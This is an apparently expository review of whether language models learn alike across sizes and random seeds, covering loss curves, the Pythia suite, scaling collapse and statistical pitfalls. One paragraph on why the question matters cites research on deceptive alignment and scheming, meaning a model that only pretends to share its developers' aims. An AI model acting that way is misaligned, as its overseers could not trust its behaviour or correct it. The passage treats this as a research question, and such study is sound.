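# Do different language models learn the same things in the same order? Evidence from training trajectories across sizes and random seeds

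## The claim that models learn alike, and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it by starting from random numbers and adjusting them over billions of examples until it predicts well. Researchers who study this process have reported several ways in which language models resemble one another as they learn. Small and large models seem to improve in much the same way. Two copies of one model, started from different random numbers, seem to learn similar things in a similar order.

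How true this claim is depends on what "similar" means, and researchers have used the word for quite different findings. Distinguishing these findings requires a few terms used in model training.

### How training works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of −ln(0.25), or about 1.39 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61.

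The number that developers usually plot is the average over many tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token | the text before it)

The exponential of the loss is the perplexity. A loss of 1.39 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 4, the same uncertainty as an even choice among four options. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of ln(50,000), about 10.8 nats, so the loss starts near that value and falls during training.

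Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the training program runs a batch of text through the model, calculates how each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) should change to lower the loss on that batch, and moves them all slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. Developers usually vary it, and a typical learning-rate schedule raises it over the first steps and then lowers it gradually for the rest of the run. A model's size is its number of weights, which ranges from millions to many billions.

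Chance usually enters training through the starting weights and the order of the training text. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so the same recipe with a new seed gives a new run. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that even extremely small perturbations in an early, chaotic phase of training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, although this sensitivity faded quickly during training.

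A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that developers save part-way through a training run. A training trajectory is a series of measurements of the same quantity at successive checkpoints, and the most familiar example is the loss curve. To plot a trajectory, researchers must also choose a progress axis, which can be steps, tokens, computation, or the loss reached so far. The choice matters when models differ in size, because one training step takes far more computation for a large model than for a small one.

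### Four different claims

The weakest version of the claim that models learn alike is shape agreement, which means the loss curves of two models have the same form. Order agreement means the models learn the same items or skills in the same order. Prediction agreement means they give similar probabilities to the same next tokens. Mechanism agreement, the strongest version, means they compute their answers internally in the same way.

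Evidence for a weaker version of the claim does not establish a stronger one, as a toy example shows. Two models are tested on just two tokens, one that depends on grammar ("She *has*") and one that depends on a fact ("The capital of Peru is *Lima*"). Their hypothetical losses, in nats, are as follows.

| Checkpoint | Model A: grammar | Model A: fact | Model A: average | Model B: grammar | Model B: fact | Model B: average |
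|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two loss curves are identical, even though model A learned the grammar first and model B learned the fact first. A real loss curve averages over thousands of tokens or more, so many more differences can cancel out. In *How a model got its weights*, the cognitive scientist Trott explains that loss curves in general average many separate things together, so nobody can tell from them what a model is learning at a given time.

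Now suppose that both models learn the grammar first and that their losses match on every token. Their predictions can still differ, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. Both models might give the correct token, "Lima", a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39 nats, while model A puts most of the remaining probability on "Cusco" and model B puts it on "Bogotá".

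Two models can make the same predictions through different mechanisms. One program can add two numbers column by column while another looks up the sum in a stored table, and they will give the same answer for every pair in the table. Neural networks can also behave alike while differing internally. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small networks on images of handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with identical weights, went through the same tasks in opposite orders and then trained on the same data. Of the 20 pairs, 16 met a preset criterion for matching behaviour, though the networks in these pairs still disagreed on about 3 per cent of predictions. Their internal activity also kept a measurable trace of the order in which each network had gone through the tasks.

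Language models show a similar gap. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how small models identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word. Across seeds of one very small model, performance on the task developed in much the same way, but the layer with the most important attention heads (components that carry information from one token's position to another's) varied.

Whether that counts as a different mechanism depends partly on the definition. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond: they can do the same job, appear at the same point in training, be in the same place in the network, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights. A finding that two models have "the same mechanism" may mean any of these.

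The ranking from weak to strong is also only approximate. Two models could learn the same skills in the same order but at different paces, which would give their loss curves different shapes. Prediction agreement is evidence about order only if it is measured throughout training, since two runs can end with the same predictions after learning in different orders.

### Earlier work on vision networks

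The question is older than large language models. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The four had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scoring between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. Li and colleagues then recorded how strongly each unit in a network responded across the test images, and matched it with the unit in the same layer of another network whose responses correlated with it most closely. In the first layer, 17 per cent of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share was 37 per cent in the second layer, 63 per cent in the third, 92 per cent in the fourth and 75 per cent in the fifth.

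Part of the mismatch comes from requiring one-to-one pairs, so these figures are weaker evidence against mechanism agreement than they appear. Two networks may hold the same information but divide it among their units differently. When Li and colleagues allowed several units to predict one unit jointly, they needed an average of only 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. This method worked poorly in the three deeper layers, and they could not tell whether the networks really differed there or the method was at fault.

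In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) studied the course of training rather than the finished network. They trained many copies of an image classifier and recorded, after each pass through the data, the fraction of copies that labelled each image correctly. Accuracy alone would not have shown whether the copies got the same images right, because three classifiers can each label two out of three images correctly while each misses a different one.

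Their study also included a null model, which many later comparisons lack. This is a calculation of how much agreement to expect if the networks shared nothing but their accuracy. If two classifiers are each right on 60 per cent of images, both will be right on only 36 per cent if they are independent, but on the full 60 per cent if they have learned the same images. With many independent copies, the fraction that gets a given image right should cluster around the average accuracy. Hacohen and colleagues instead found that, at any moment in the training of 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard vision network, nearly all copies got a given image right or nearly all got it wrong. As training went on, images moved from the group that nearly all copies got wrong to the group that nearly all got right.

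Different network designs also learned images in a similar order. Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by the fraction of copies that got it right, averaged over all of training, so images learned early scored high. These scores correlated at 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 networks, at 0.97 between ResNet-50 and another design, DenseNet, and at 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much weaker AlexNet. The stronger network first learned the images the weaker one had learned, then learned others.

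The common order vanished when the networks had to memorise random labels, and it vanished or weakened badly on artificial data sets that Hacohen and colleagues made for the study. AdaBoost, a non-neural method, learned a set of natural images in an order that correlated only weakly (0.35) with that of the neural networks. So the common order seems to require both neural networks and natural data. The study is good evidence for order agreement among classifiers, but less direct evidence about language models, because its only text task was sorting programming questions into 20 categories, which is very different from predicting the next token.

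A little later, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the best-known statement of the strongest version of the claim. It made three "speculative claims" about neural networks, the third of which, called universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is something in the input that a unit or group of units responds to, such as a curve, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues had found units that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four vision networks, but they described their evidence as anecdotal.

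They also explained why correlations like those Li and colleagues measured cannot settle whether different models learn the same features. A fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector will respond to many of the same photographs, although they detect different things. A proper test would require establishing what several features are, finding them in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them.

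### The Pythia suite

Outsiders could do little of this while developers published only finished language models, or models with a few checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, says that public suites of models with intermediate checkpoints made systematic study of training trajectories possible. Its main example is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Much of the evidence on whether language models learn alike comes from studies of Pythia.

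In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates, for a total of 16 models. The eight models trained on each version received the same text in the same order. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in total. Each model has 154 checkpoints, with one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

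The early checkpoints are useful because they can show changes that the evenly spaced ones miss. *Basic facts about language models during training*, a post from the AI company Conjecture that compared plots of Pythia models' internal statistics, used only the evenly spaced checkpoints. The first of these after the start comes at about two billion tokens of training, so the post could not show what happened before then.

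The design holds a great deal constant, but other things change along with size. The learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest. Depth does not rise steadily, since the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. The Conjecture post also mentions inconsistencies between sizes in the learning-rate schedule, although its authors, after talking to the Pythia team, thought these were unlikely to have affected their findings. The shared data order helps comparison, but it could itself make trajectories look alike. The original release also had only one run per size, so nobody could compare the difference between two sizes with the difference between two seeds until more seeds of the smaller models were released.

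In the first experiments on the suite, Biderman and colleagues found that a small model's trajectory does not always predict a large one's. After about 65,000 steps, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose key terms were common in the training text. The researchers did not find this link at earlier checkpoints, and it was largely absent from the smaller models throughout training.

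### Why the answer matters

Most research on the inside of language models looks at one model, and often at one checkpoint. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that when someone finds a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 model, we typically do not know whether the next size up has it, or whether the same model would have it if trained with another seed. If models agree in mechanism, researchers can study a small model and expect much of what they find to hold elsewhere. If models agree only in the shape of their loss curves, researchers have no basis for expecting this. Olah and colleagues described the same two possibilities. If models agree, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. Otherwise, they would have to study a handful of important models one at a time.

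The answer also bears on a debate in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, what a model learns early affects how it turns out, and small changes in training can lead to different results. Safety tests halfway through training would then be informative about the finished model, but two companies following roughly the same recipe might produce models that differ in important behaviour. If path dependence is low, training runs produce similar models, but changes late in training can undo whatever an early test found. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers each scenario separately and asks how likely training is to produce a model that only pretends to share its developers'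 aims. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith cautions that arguments about the path may turn out to be irrelevant, for instance if training in effect compares the possible final models directly.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* proposes measuring variation between seeds, among other things, and does not claim to know which scenario is real. One commenter on the post suggested testing prediction agreement by comparing the probabilities that several GPT-2 runs with different seeds assign to each token. Another doubted that one answer applies to all training processes, and added that low path dependence is very hard to prove because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically every input.

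Even if every run learns the same things in the same order, the finished model might still depend heavily on that order. Comparing ordinary runs would not reveal this, because the order never varies. To find out, someone has to force a different order on the model, as Mutlu did with the handwritten digits.

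## Whole loss curves compared across model sizes

Every training run produces a loss curve, so loss curves are the easiest evidence to collect on whether models learn alike. The most direct comparison plots the unadjusted curves of models of different sizes on the same axes. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) did this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales*, using networks that differed in width, the number of units in each layer. Early in training, wide networks had nearly identical loss curves and also agreed on individual test examples. These similarities lasted throughout training on an easy image task but gradually weakened on harder tasks, including language modelling.

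Raw curves therefore agree only for a while, as they must if larger models end at lower losses. Later researchers asked whether the curves have the same shape after adjusting for run length and final loss.

### Rescaling the curves

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled each model's loss curve as follows:

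F(x) = (L(xT) − L*) / (L(T) − L*)

Here T is the total length of that model's training run, and x is the fraction of the run completed. L(xT) is the loss at that point, and L(T) is the loss at the end. L* is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was or how long it trained, because the data are partly unpredictable. The formula gives the loss above L* at each point as a multiple of the loss above L* at the end.

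Suppose L* is 1.7 nats. A large model has a loss of 2.7 halfway through training and 2.5 at the end, so F(0.5) = 1.0/0.8 = 1.25. A small model has a loss of 3.7 halfway through and 3.3 at the end, so F(0.5) = 2.0/1.6 = 1.25. The models have different losses at both stages, but their rescaled curves meet at the halfway point. If the rescaled curves match throughout training, they are said to collapse, a physics term for when measurements of different systems fall on one curve after rescaling.

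Qiu and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with about 10 million to 80 million parameters. In one task, the models predicted the brightness of the next pixel in small greyscale images, read row by row. In the other, they predicted the next character in records of chess games. A third experiment used simpler networks to fit an artificial mathematical function.

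For a given amount of computation, developers can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer, and one combination of model size and training length gives the lowest loss. Qiu and colleagues used test runs to estimate this compute-optimal length for each size, so they trained larger models for longer.

Qiu and colleagues then measured how much the curves differed by dividing the standard deviation of F across all sizes and seeds by its mean at each value of x. They compared this number with a noise floor, which is how much the excess loss of a single model size varied between seeds, also relative to the mean. With a constant learning rate, the two numbers were similar for most of training. When the learning rate instead fell to zero, the rescaled curves differed by less than the noise floor for up to the last half of training, a result they call supercollapse.

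### Why the curves fall together

Their explanation begins with the observation that, at a constant learning rate, the loss curves closely fit a sum of power laws. Leaving out constant multipliers, the loss of a model with N parameters after t tokens is

L = L* + t^(−μ) + N^(−ν)

The second term is the excess loss due to limited training, and the third is the excess loss due to limited size. The exponents μ and ν are positive constants. Computation is proportional to t × N, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Loss is lowest when μ × t^(−μ) = ν × N^(−ν), where a small change in model size lowers one term as much as it raises the other.

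At the end of a compute-optimal run, the two excess terms therefore have a fixed ratio, r = ν/μ, whatever the model's size. Substituting this into the formula for F gives

F(x) = (r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The model size N cancels out, so every model in the family has the same rescaled curve. N also cancels if every run lasts, for example, twice its compute-optimal length, because the ratio is still the same for every size. Qiu and colleagues take the power laws as given and don't explain why loss should follow them.

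Most real runs lower the learning rate as they go, and their curves do not follow this equation. They still collapse, but onto a different common curve for each schedule. Qiu and colleagues explain this by gradient noise. Each adjustment to the weights depends on a single batch, so it is partly random, and this randomness raises the loss somewhat. The increase shrinks as the learning rate falls. When Qiu and colleagues measured the noise, its ratio to the excess loss depended on the fraction of training completed but hardly on model size. Lowering the learning rate therefore bends every model's curve by about the same proportion at the same stage of training.

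Supercollapse also depends on chance fluctuations persisting within a run. A run that is 1 per cent above its expected excess loss 80 per cent of the way through training will probably still be high at the end. Dividing by that run's own final excess loss cancels the fluctuation the two points share and leaves only the noise that arises between them. This remaining noise is small because a falling learning rate adds little noise late in training.

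This also makes supercollapse less surprising than it sounds. The collapse measure uses curves that have each been divided by their own final value, but the noise floor is calculated without that division. Qiu and colleagues point out that if they had divided by the average final loss across seeds instead, the deviation would have risen back to the noise floor. A like-for-like baseline would be the spread between seeds of one size after the same division. Still, the collapse measure includes any differences between sizes, so those differences must also be small, whichever baseline is used.

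### How collapse fails

In several of these experiments, the curves failed to collapse when the subtracted value was far from the estimated irreducible loss or when run length grew too steeply with model size. In the chess task, the best run length grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (an exponent of 1.02), and raising the exponent to 1.2 visibly separated the curves.

Whether the curves coincided also depended on how the learning rate was set. Qiu and colleagues normally used maximal update parametrisation, or µP, a set of rules for adjusting starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. When they instead gave the simpler networks the same learning rate at every width, the curves no longer coincided, even among the smaller networks, whose final losses were almost the same under either rule. Comparing only final losses can therefore miss a difference in training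 that shows up in the whole curve.

The experiments were small, and most varied only width. When Qiu and colleagues varied depth, the curves agreed fairly well but with a slight shift, and they were unsure of the cause.

### Collapse in language models

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested the idea on language models with about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They changed width, depth, batch size and other settings together, as developers do in practice. Across about 600 loss curves in their first set of experiments, they found that three things control a curve's shape, and all three must match across sizes for the curves to collapse.

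One factor in the shape of a loss curve is the learning-rate schedule, expressed as a function of the fraction of training completed. Another is the number of training tokens per parameter, which a common rule of thumb puts at about 20 for compute-optimal training. Models trained on many more tokens per parameter make most of their progress early in the run, and their curves then flatten.

The remaining control is the AdamW timescale. AdamW is a widely used method for updating weights that also shrinks each weight slightly towards zero at every step, which developers call weight decay. Old updates gradually fade as a result, and the current weights are in effect a moving average of recent updates. The timescale measures how far back that average reaches, as a fraction of the whole run:

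τ = B / (η × λ × D)

B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay strength and D the number of training tokens. A τ of 0.2 means that the weights average over roughly the last fifth of training. Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately in a 610-million-parameter model. Runs with the same τ had very similar loss curves, regardless of which setting was varied to reach that τ.

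They then trained the Celerity family of five models with these controls matched. At 80 tokens per parameter, the training loss curves collapsed tightly, as did the curves for loss on text held out from training, apart from the first few checkpoints. At 20 tokens per parameter, there were small early differences, which Bergsma and colleagues attribute to the models spending different shares of training on the initial rise in learning rate. At 234, the larger models separated late in training because their loss fell unusually far on the training text but not on held-out text.

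Ordinary model families often do not meet these conditions. In Meta's Llama 2 family, for example, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models both trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 286 and 154 tokens per parameter, and the family's rescaled curves do not coincide. The Pythia models also trained on the same amount of text as each other, so the smallest saw roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. By this account, we should not expect Pythia's rescaled curves to coincide, and if they did not, that would not show that its small and large models learned different things.

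### Varying batch sizes and image generators

Research in 2026 has extended collapse to other kinds of training. In *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, Li, Bu and Xu (2026) changed the batch size during training using a formula they derived. Their four models had 0.4 billion to 2 billion parameters and used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Every run used the same number of training tokens per parameter.

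When the batch size changes during training, half the steps no longer means half the tokens, so steps and tokens give different measures of progress. The rescaled curves collapsed with either measure, but each result implies the other. For a given learning-rate schedule, the formula changes the batch size in the same pattern at every model size, so a given fraction of the steps corresponds to the same fraction of the tokens in every model.

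Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ABRA*, found collapse in text-to-image diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture that fits a written description. They plotted rescaled curves for six models, each trained to 200 image tokens per parameter. They trained the three smallest, which had 60 million to 250 million parameters, with four seeds each. After the first 15 per cent of training, the differences between these three sizes were at or below the noise floor. They had to smooth the noisy training loss to see this, and they had no seed comparison for the three larger models.

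They conclude that the family is at or near its compute-optimal setting. Collapse alone is weak support for that, because runs at any constant multiple of the optimal length also collapse in the theory of Qiu and colleagues. The Celerity models collapsed at 80 tokens per parameter, four times the usual optimum for language models.

### What collapse shows about learning

Some of the agreement comes from the rescaling. At x = 1, the formula's numerator and denominator are equal, so every curve ends at 1, and curves that fall smoothly to a shared endpoint will look alike near it. Agreement in the last few per cent of training is therefore weak evidence that loss curves have the same shape across model sizes.

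Researchers must also decide how to treat the irreducible loss, L*, because nobody can observe it directly. Qiu and colleagues estimated it from the final losses of models of different sizes, and found that subtracting this estimate gave the best collapse. Bergsma and colleagues found that their curves lined up best without subtraction, which amounts to setting L* to zero. Skipping the subtraction also makes percentage differences between runs smaller. If two runs differ by 0.02 nats and the final loss is 2.5 nats, the gap is 0.8 per cent of the final loss. If 1.7 of those nats are irreducible, the same gap is 2.5 per cent of the excess. Percentages from studies that treat L* differently are therefore not comparable.

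The rescaling also removes information about the models. Suppose two models each train for 10,000 steps, and their excess losses after t steps are 8 × t^(−0.3) and 5 × t^(−0.3).

| Steps | Excess loss, first model | Excess loss, second model | F(x), both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The 8 and the 5 cancel, so both rescaled curves are x^(−0.3). The curves would still match if the first model had trained on French novels and the second on computer code, because the two models only need to share the exponent, the rate at which their progress slows. A shared exponent also doesn't show which tokens improved when.

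An experiment by Bergsma and colleagues comes close to this hypothetical case. They compared Celerity models with their earlier models, which had a different training text mixture, vocabulary and network design, and a quarter of the context length. With the same number of tokens per parameter and similar timescales, the curves still loosely collapsed. Bergsma and colleagues take this as a sign that the common shape is robust, which it is for the purpose of predicting training runs. But the result also weakens the argument that models with similar curves learn the same things, because the shape stayed much the same when the material to be learned changed.

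The training data does affect what a model can do. Bergsma and colleagues trained two models with the same 900-million-parameter configuration, one on the Celerity mixture, which is rich in educational text, mathematics and code, and the other on a general collection. The Celerity model scored 39.7 per cent on a set of school science questions, compared with 30.9 per cent for the general model. The general model did better on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, scoring 55.5 per cent to the Celerity model's 47.9.

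The image generators give a similar reason for caution within a single family. Chickering and colleagues asked how best to divide computation between a larger model and more data, and the answer depended on what they measured. As computation grew, putting more of it into data gave better scores for how closely the generated pictures resembled real ones, while putting more into model size gave a better score for how well the pictures matched their descriptions. Loss is one summary of a model's performance, and other abilities may not improve at the same rate.

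The formula alone does not make curves collapse. The Llama 2 curves do not coincide under it, and neither do those from the badly scaled runs of Qiu and colleagues. Fixing one endpoint also leaves the rest of the curve free to vary. The common shape can also be used to make predictions about runs that were not used to find it. Bergsma and colleagues fitted an equation for the curve to models with 111 million parameters, and it closely matched the curve of a 3.3-billion-parameter model whose training took about 1,000 times as much computation. In two tests with larger models, they used the equation to pick the best weight-decay setting, or one almost as good, after 10 to 30 per cent of training.

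Collapse has also helped to diagnose a fault in a real training run. When the 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model was being trained, its loss began to rise visibly only after 90 per cent of the run. Comparing its curve with the rescaled curve of the 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had started at around 60 per cent, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. The code that calculated the loss had a numerical error that appeared only with batches of certain sizes. After the team fixed the error and resumed from an earlier point, the run followed the expected curve.

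Collapse is good evidence that models' loss curves have the same shape, provided the models follow matched recipes. The evidence concerns how fast the models improve relative to their final loss.

### Plotting one loss against another

A different approach compares models by the loss they have reached instead of by training time. Researchers plot a model's score on a task, or its loss on a second set of text, against its pretraining loss, which is its loss on the general text it first learns from. A small model late in training can then be compared with a large model early in training. If the points from all models fall on one line, a model's pretraining loss predicts its other results regardless of its size.

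In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models that differed in size and amount of training but shared the same training text, tokenization and architecture. Models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models of every size scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain threshold, and then began to improve.

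This goes further than collapse because it links loss to particular abilities. If every model begins to improve on a task at the same loss, and that loss differs between two tasks, then every model acquires those two abilities in the same order. The evidence is still coarse, because models with equal scores may answer different questions correctly.

*LLMs on the Line*, by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), examined what determines these lines when both axes are losses. The training data had by far the greatest influence. Model size, the settings of the training method and even large changes in design made little difference. One such change was replacing a transformer with Mamba, a network that passes information along a text quite differently. These results may mean that the data largely determine what any competent model learns. But if such different designs fall on the same line,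 we can't use the line to tell whether two models work the same way internally.

Models with equal loss do not always have equal ability, either. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used simplified data sets on which models could reach the lowest loss statistically possible. Models that reached this minimum still performed differently on later tasks, depending on their size, the training algorithm, and how long training continued after the loss stopped falling. The better performers tended to be in flatter regions of the space of possible weights, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

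The two results are compatible, because Du and colleagues compared ordinary runs of one recipe while the loss was still falling, and Liu and colleagues looked for exceptions after the loss had reached its minimum. Loss can be a good guide to task scores for models trained the same way on the same text. But if the training method changes, or training continues after the loss has levelled off, two models with the same loss may have learned different things.

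## Why similar-looking curves can mislead

Two models' curves can match for several reasons that have little to do with what the models learned, and each reason needs a different check. The match may come from averaging, from a trend that nearly all training produces, from inputs the runs shared, from a common cause such as word frequency, or from how the researchers chose to draw the plot.

### Averaging over many tokens

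Two models can have identical loss curves even if they learn in opposite orders. Suppose the loss on each token in a test text falls from 6 nats to 2 when a model learns it. If one model learns the first half of the text before the middle checkpoint and the other learns the second half, and each learns the rest afterwards, both have an average loss of 6 nats at the start, 4 at the middle checkpoint and 2 at the end.

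At the middle checkpoint, the two models have the same average loss, but their losses differ by 4 nats on every token, so the probabilities they assign to the correct token differ by a factor of about 55. Subtracting one average from the other hides this because differences in opposite directions cancel. Averaging the absolute difference on each token gives 4 nats instead of 0.

The problem grows with the number of things a model has to learn. If the text divides into ten equal groups, each with the same fall in loss, a model can learn them in 3,628,800 orders, all of which give the same average curve. The curve will also look smooth if the groups are small, even when the model learns each group in one jump. If the loss on each of 1,000 tokens drops suddenly from 6 to 2 nats, a single drop lowers the average by only 0.004 nats.

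Real training seems to work partly like this. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) divided a training run into ten intervals and plotted five tokens learned in each. Each token's loss was noisy but fell from a higher level to a lower one over a limited stretch of training. The study chose tokens with a strong signal, so the plots show that such drops occur throughout training, but not that every token is learned this way. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) found something similar for groups of examples. Its method splits changes in loss along different directions in the space of weights, then groups examples whose losses change together. It found breakthroughs in arithmetic and in English text that the average loss had hidden.

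### A common downward trend

Researchers often measure the similarity of two curves with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how close their relationship is to a straight line. The coefficient works badly for loss curves because nearly all of them fall quickly at first and slowly later.

The second and third columns below give the excess loss of two hypothetical models after t units of training. The other columns give small deviations from those trends, which become relevant shortly.

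| t | A: 4 × t^(−0.5) | B: 4 × t^(−0.3) | A's deviation | B's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.25 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 2.14 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.74 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The two trends correlate at 0.997, although the models learn at different rates. Halving the excess loss takes four times as much training for model A and about ten times as much for model B.

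Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the proportion of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.9512, and by the usual test the odds against getting it by chance were many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was meaningless, though he could imagine someone attributing both declines to the progress of science.

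The usual test assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. Yule's two series violated this assumption because both tended to fall for years on end, so 46 years of data contained far less evidence than 46 independent observations would. Yule then made unrelated artificial series and calculated 600 correlations between ten-value samples. When successive changes in a series tended to go in the same direction, about 58 per cent of the correlations were stronger than 0.8, positive or negative, and over a third were stronger than 0.9.

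Loss curves are even more misleading than Yule's artificial series. His series could rise or fall, so their nonsense correlations were negative about as often as positive. Loss curves fall, so any two will almost certainly have a strong positive correlation.

Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Yule expected the link between marriages and deaths to disappear over a much longer period, but loss curves keep falling for as long as training works. More data may not help even when the series have no fixed direction. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, notes that Yule's simulated correlations between some kinds of independent, wandering series did not seem to converge. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 would therefore make the plot smoother but the correlation no more meaningful.

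A better approach is to remove the trend from each curve and compare what remains, called the residuals. Suppose each curve is its trend plus the deviations in the table. Whenever model A is above its trend, model B is below its own by the same amount, so the residuals correlate at −1 even though the full curves correlate at 0.992.

To remove the trend, we have to estimate it and subtract it. A common shortcut is to compare the changes in loss from one checkpoint to the next, but this doesn't remove the trend, because the changes also shrink steadily. For the two trends in the table, without the deviations, the changes correlate at 0.998, slightly higher than the losses did.

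Part of that trend may come from optimisation in general rather than from language. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) trained language models without a preset learning-rate schedule. After an initial period, the loss closely followed a constant plus a term proportional to 1/√t. This is the theoretical worst-case rate for convex problems, a much simpler class in which the loss surface is a single bowl. The constant was 2.072 for a model with 500 million parameters and 1.887 for one with 2 billion. Any two curves of this form correlate at exactly 1, whatever their constants, and the theory behind the rate does not depend on what the models are learning.

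### Shared batches and a shared schedule

Removing the trend from two curves leaves small rises and falls, which can also match. Training loss is usually the loss on the current batch, and some batches are harder to predict than others. If two models see the same batches in the same order, a batch full of unusual code will push up both curves at the same step.

Suppose batch difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, and each model adds its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The residuals of the two models will then have a correlation of

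0.05² / (0.05² + 0.02²) = 0.86

This high correlation reflects the difficulty of the batches and would appear even if the models were learning quite different things from them. Measuring every checkpoint on one fixed set of held-out text removes this effect. Seeing the data in the same order can still make the curves similar, because a stretch of legal documents may make both models temporarily better at legal text and worse at other text. Ruling that out requires training runs with different data orders.

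A shared learning-rate schedule affects the broader shape of the curve. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) compared the held-out loss of a 210-million-parameter model with a theoretical bound for convex problems under two schedules, one that lowers the learning rate gradually and one that holds it steady before a final decline. Under both schedules, the bound had a very similar shape to the real loss curve. The match was close enough that the study could improve the training of two small models by using the theory to choose learning rates.

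Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theory does not guarantee this match, but it still gives us a baseline. If two models' curves bend downwards when the learning rate starts to fall, and the curve from a formula with no information about language bends there too, the shared bend is not evidence that the models were learning the same things.

### The Conjecture post on Pythia

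Conjecture's 2023 post, *Basic facts about language models during training*, shows how hard these explanations are to separate. It examined five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and plotted the distribution of their weights at each checkpoint. The weights that attention heads use to choose which earlier tokens to read and what to take from them initially followed a bell curve. At about step 20,000 of 143,000, these weights shifted fairly suddenly in all five models to a distribution with more extreme values.

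Several other measurements also changed direction between steps 20,000 and 40,000. The overall size of the weights in the models' feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, rose quickly, peaked in this period and then declined, though only slightly in the largest model. The researchers were surprised by how consistent almost all of these effects were across model sizes, and suggested that the consistency might reflect basic facts about the network design or the data.

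They also suspected the learning-rate schedule, and asked in the comments whether the warm-up, the initial rise in learning rate, ended around then. A member of the Pythia team replied that the warm-up took up the first 10 per cent of training, which would be 14,300 steps. The changes therefore came fairly soon after the learning rate peaked, but the team member knew of nothing special that happened when they occurred.

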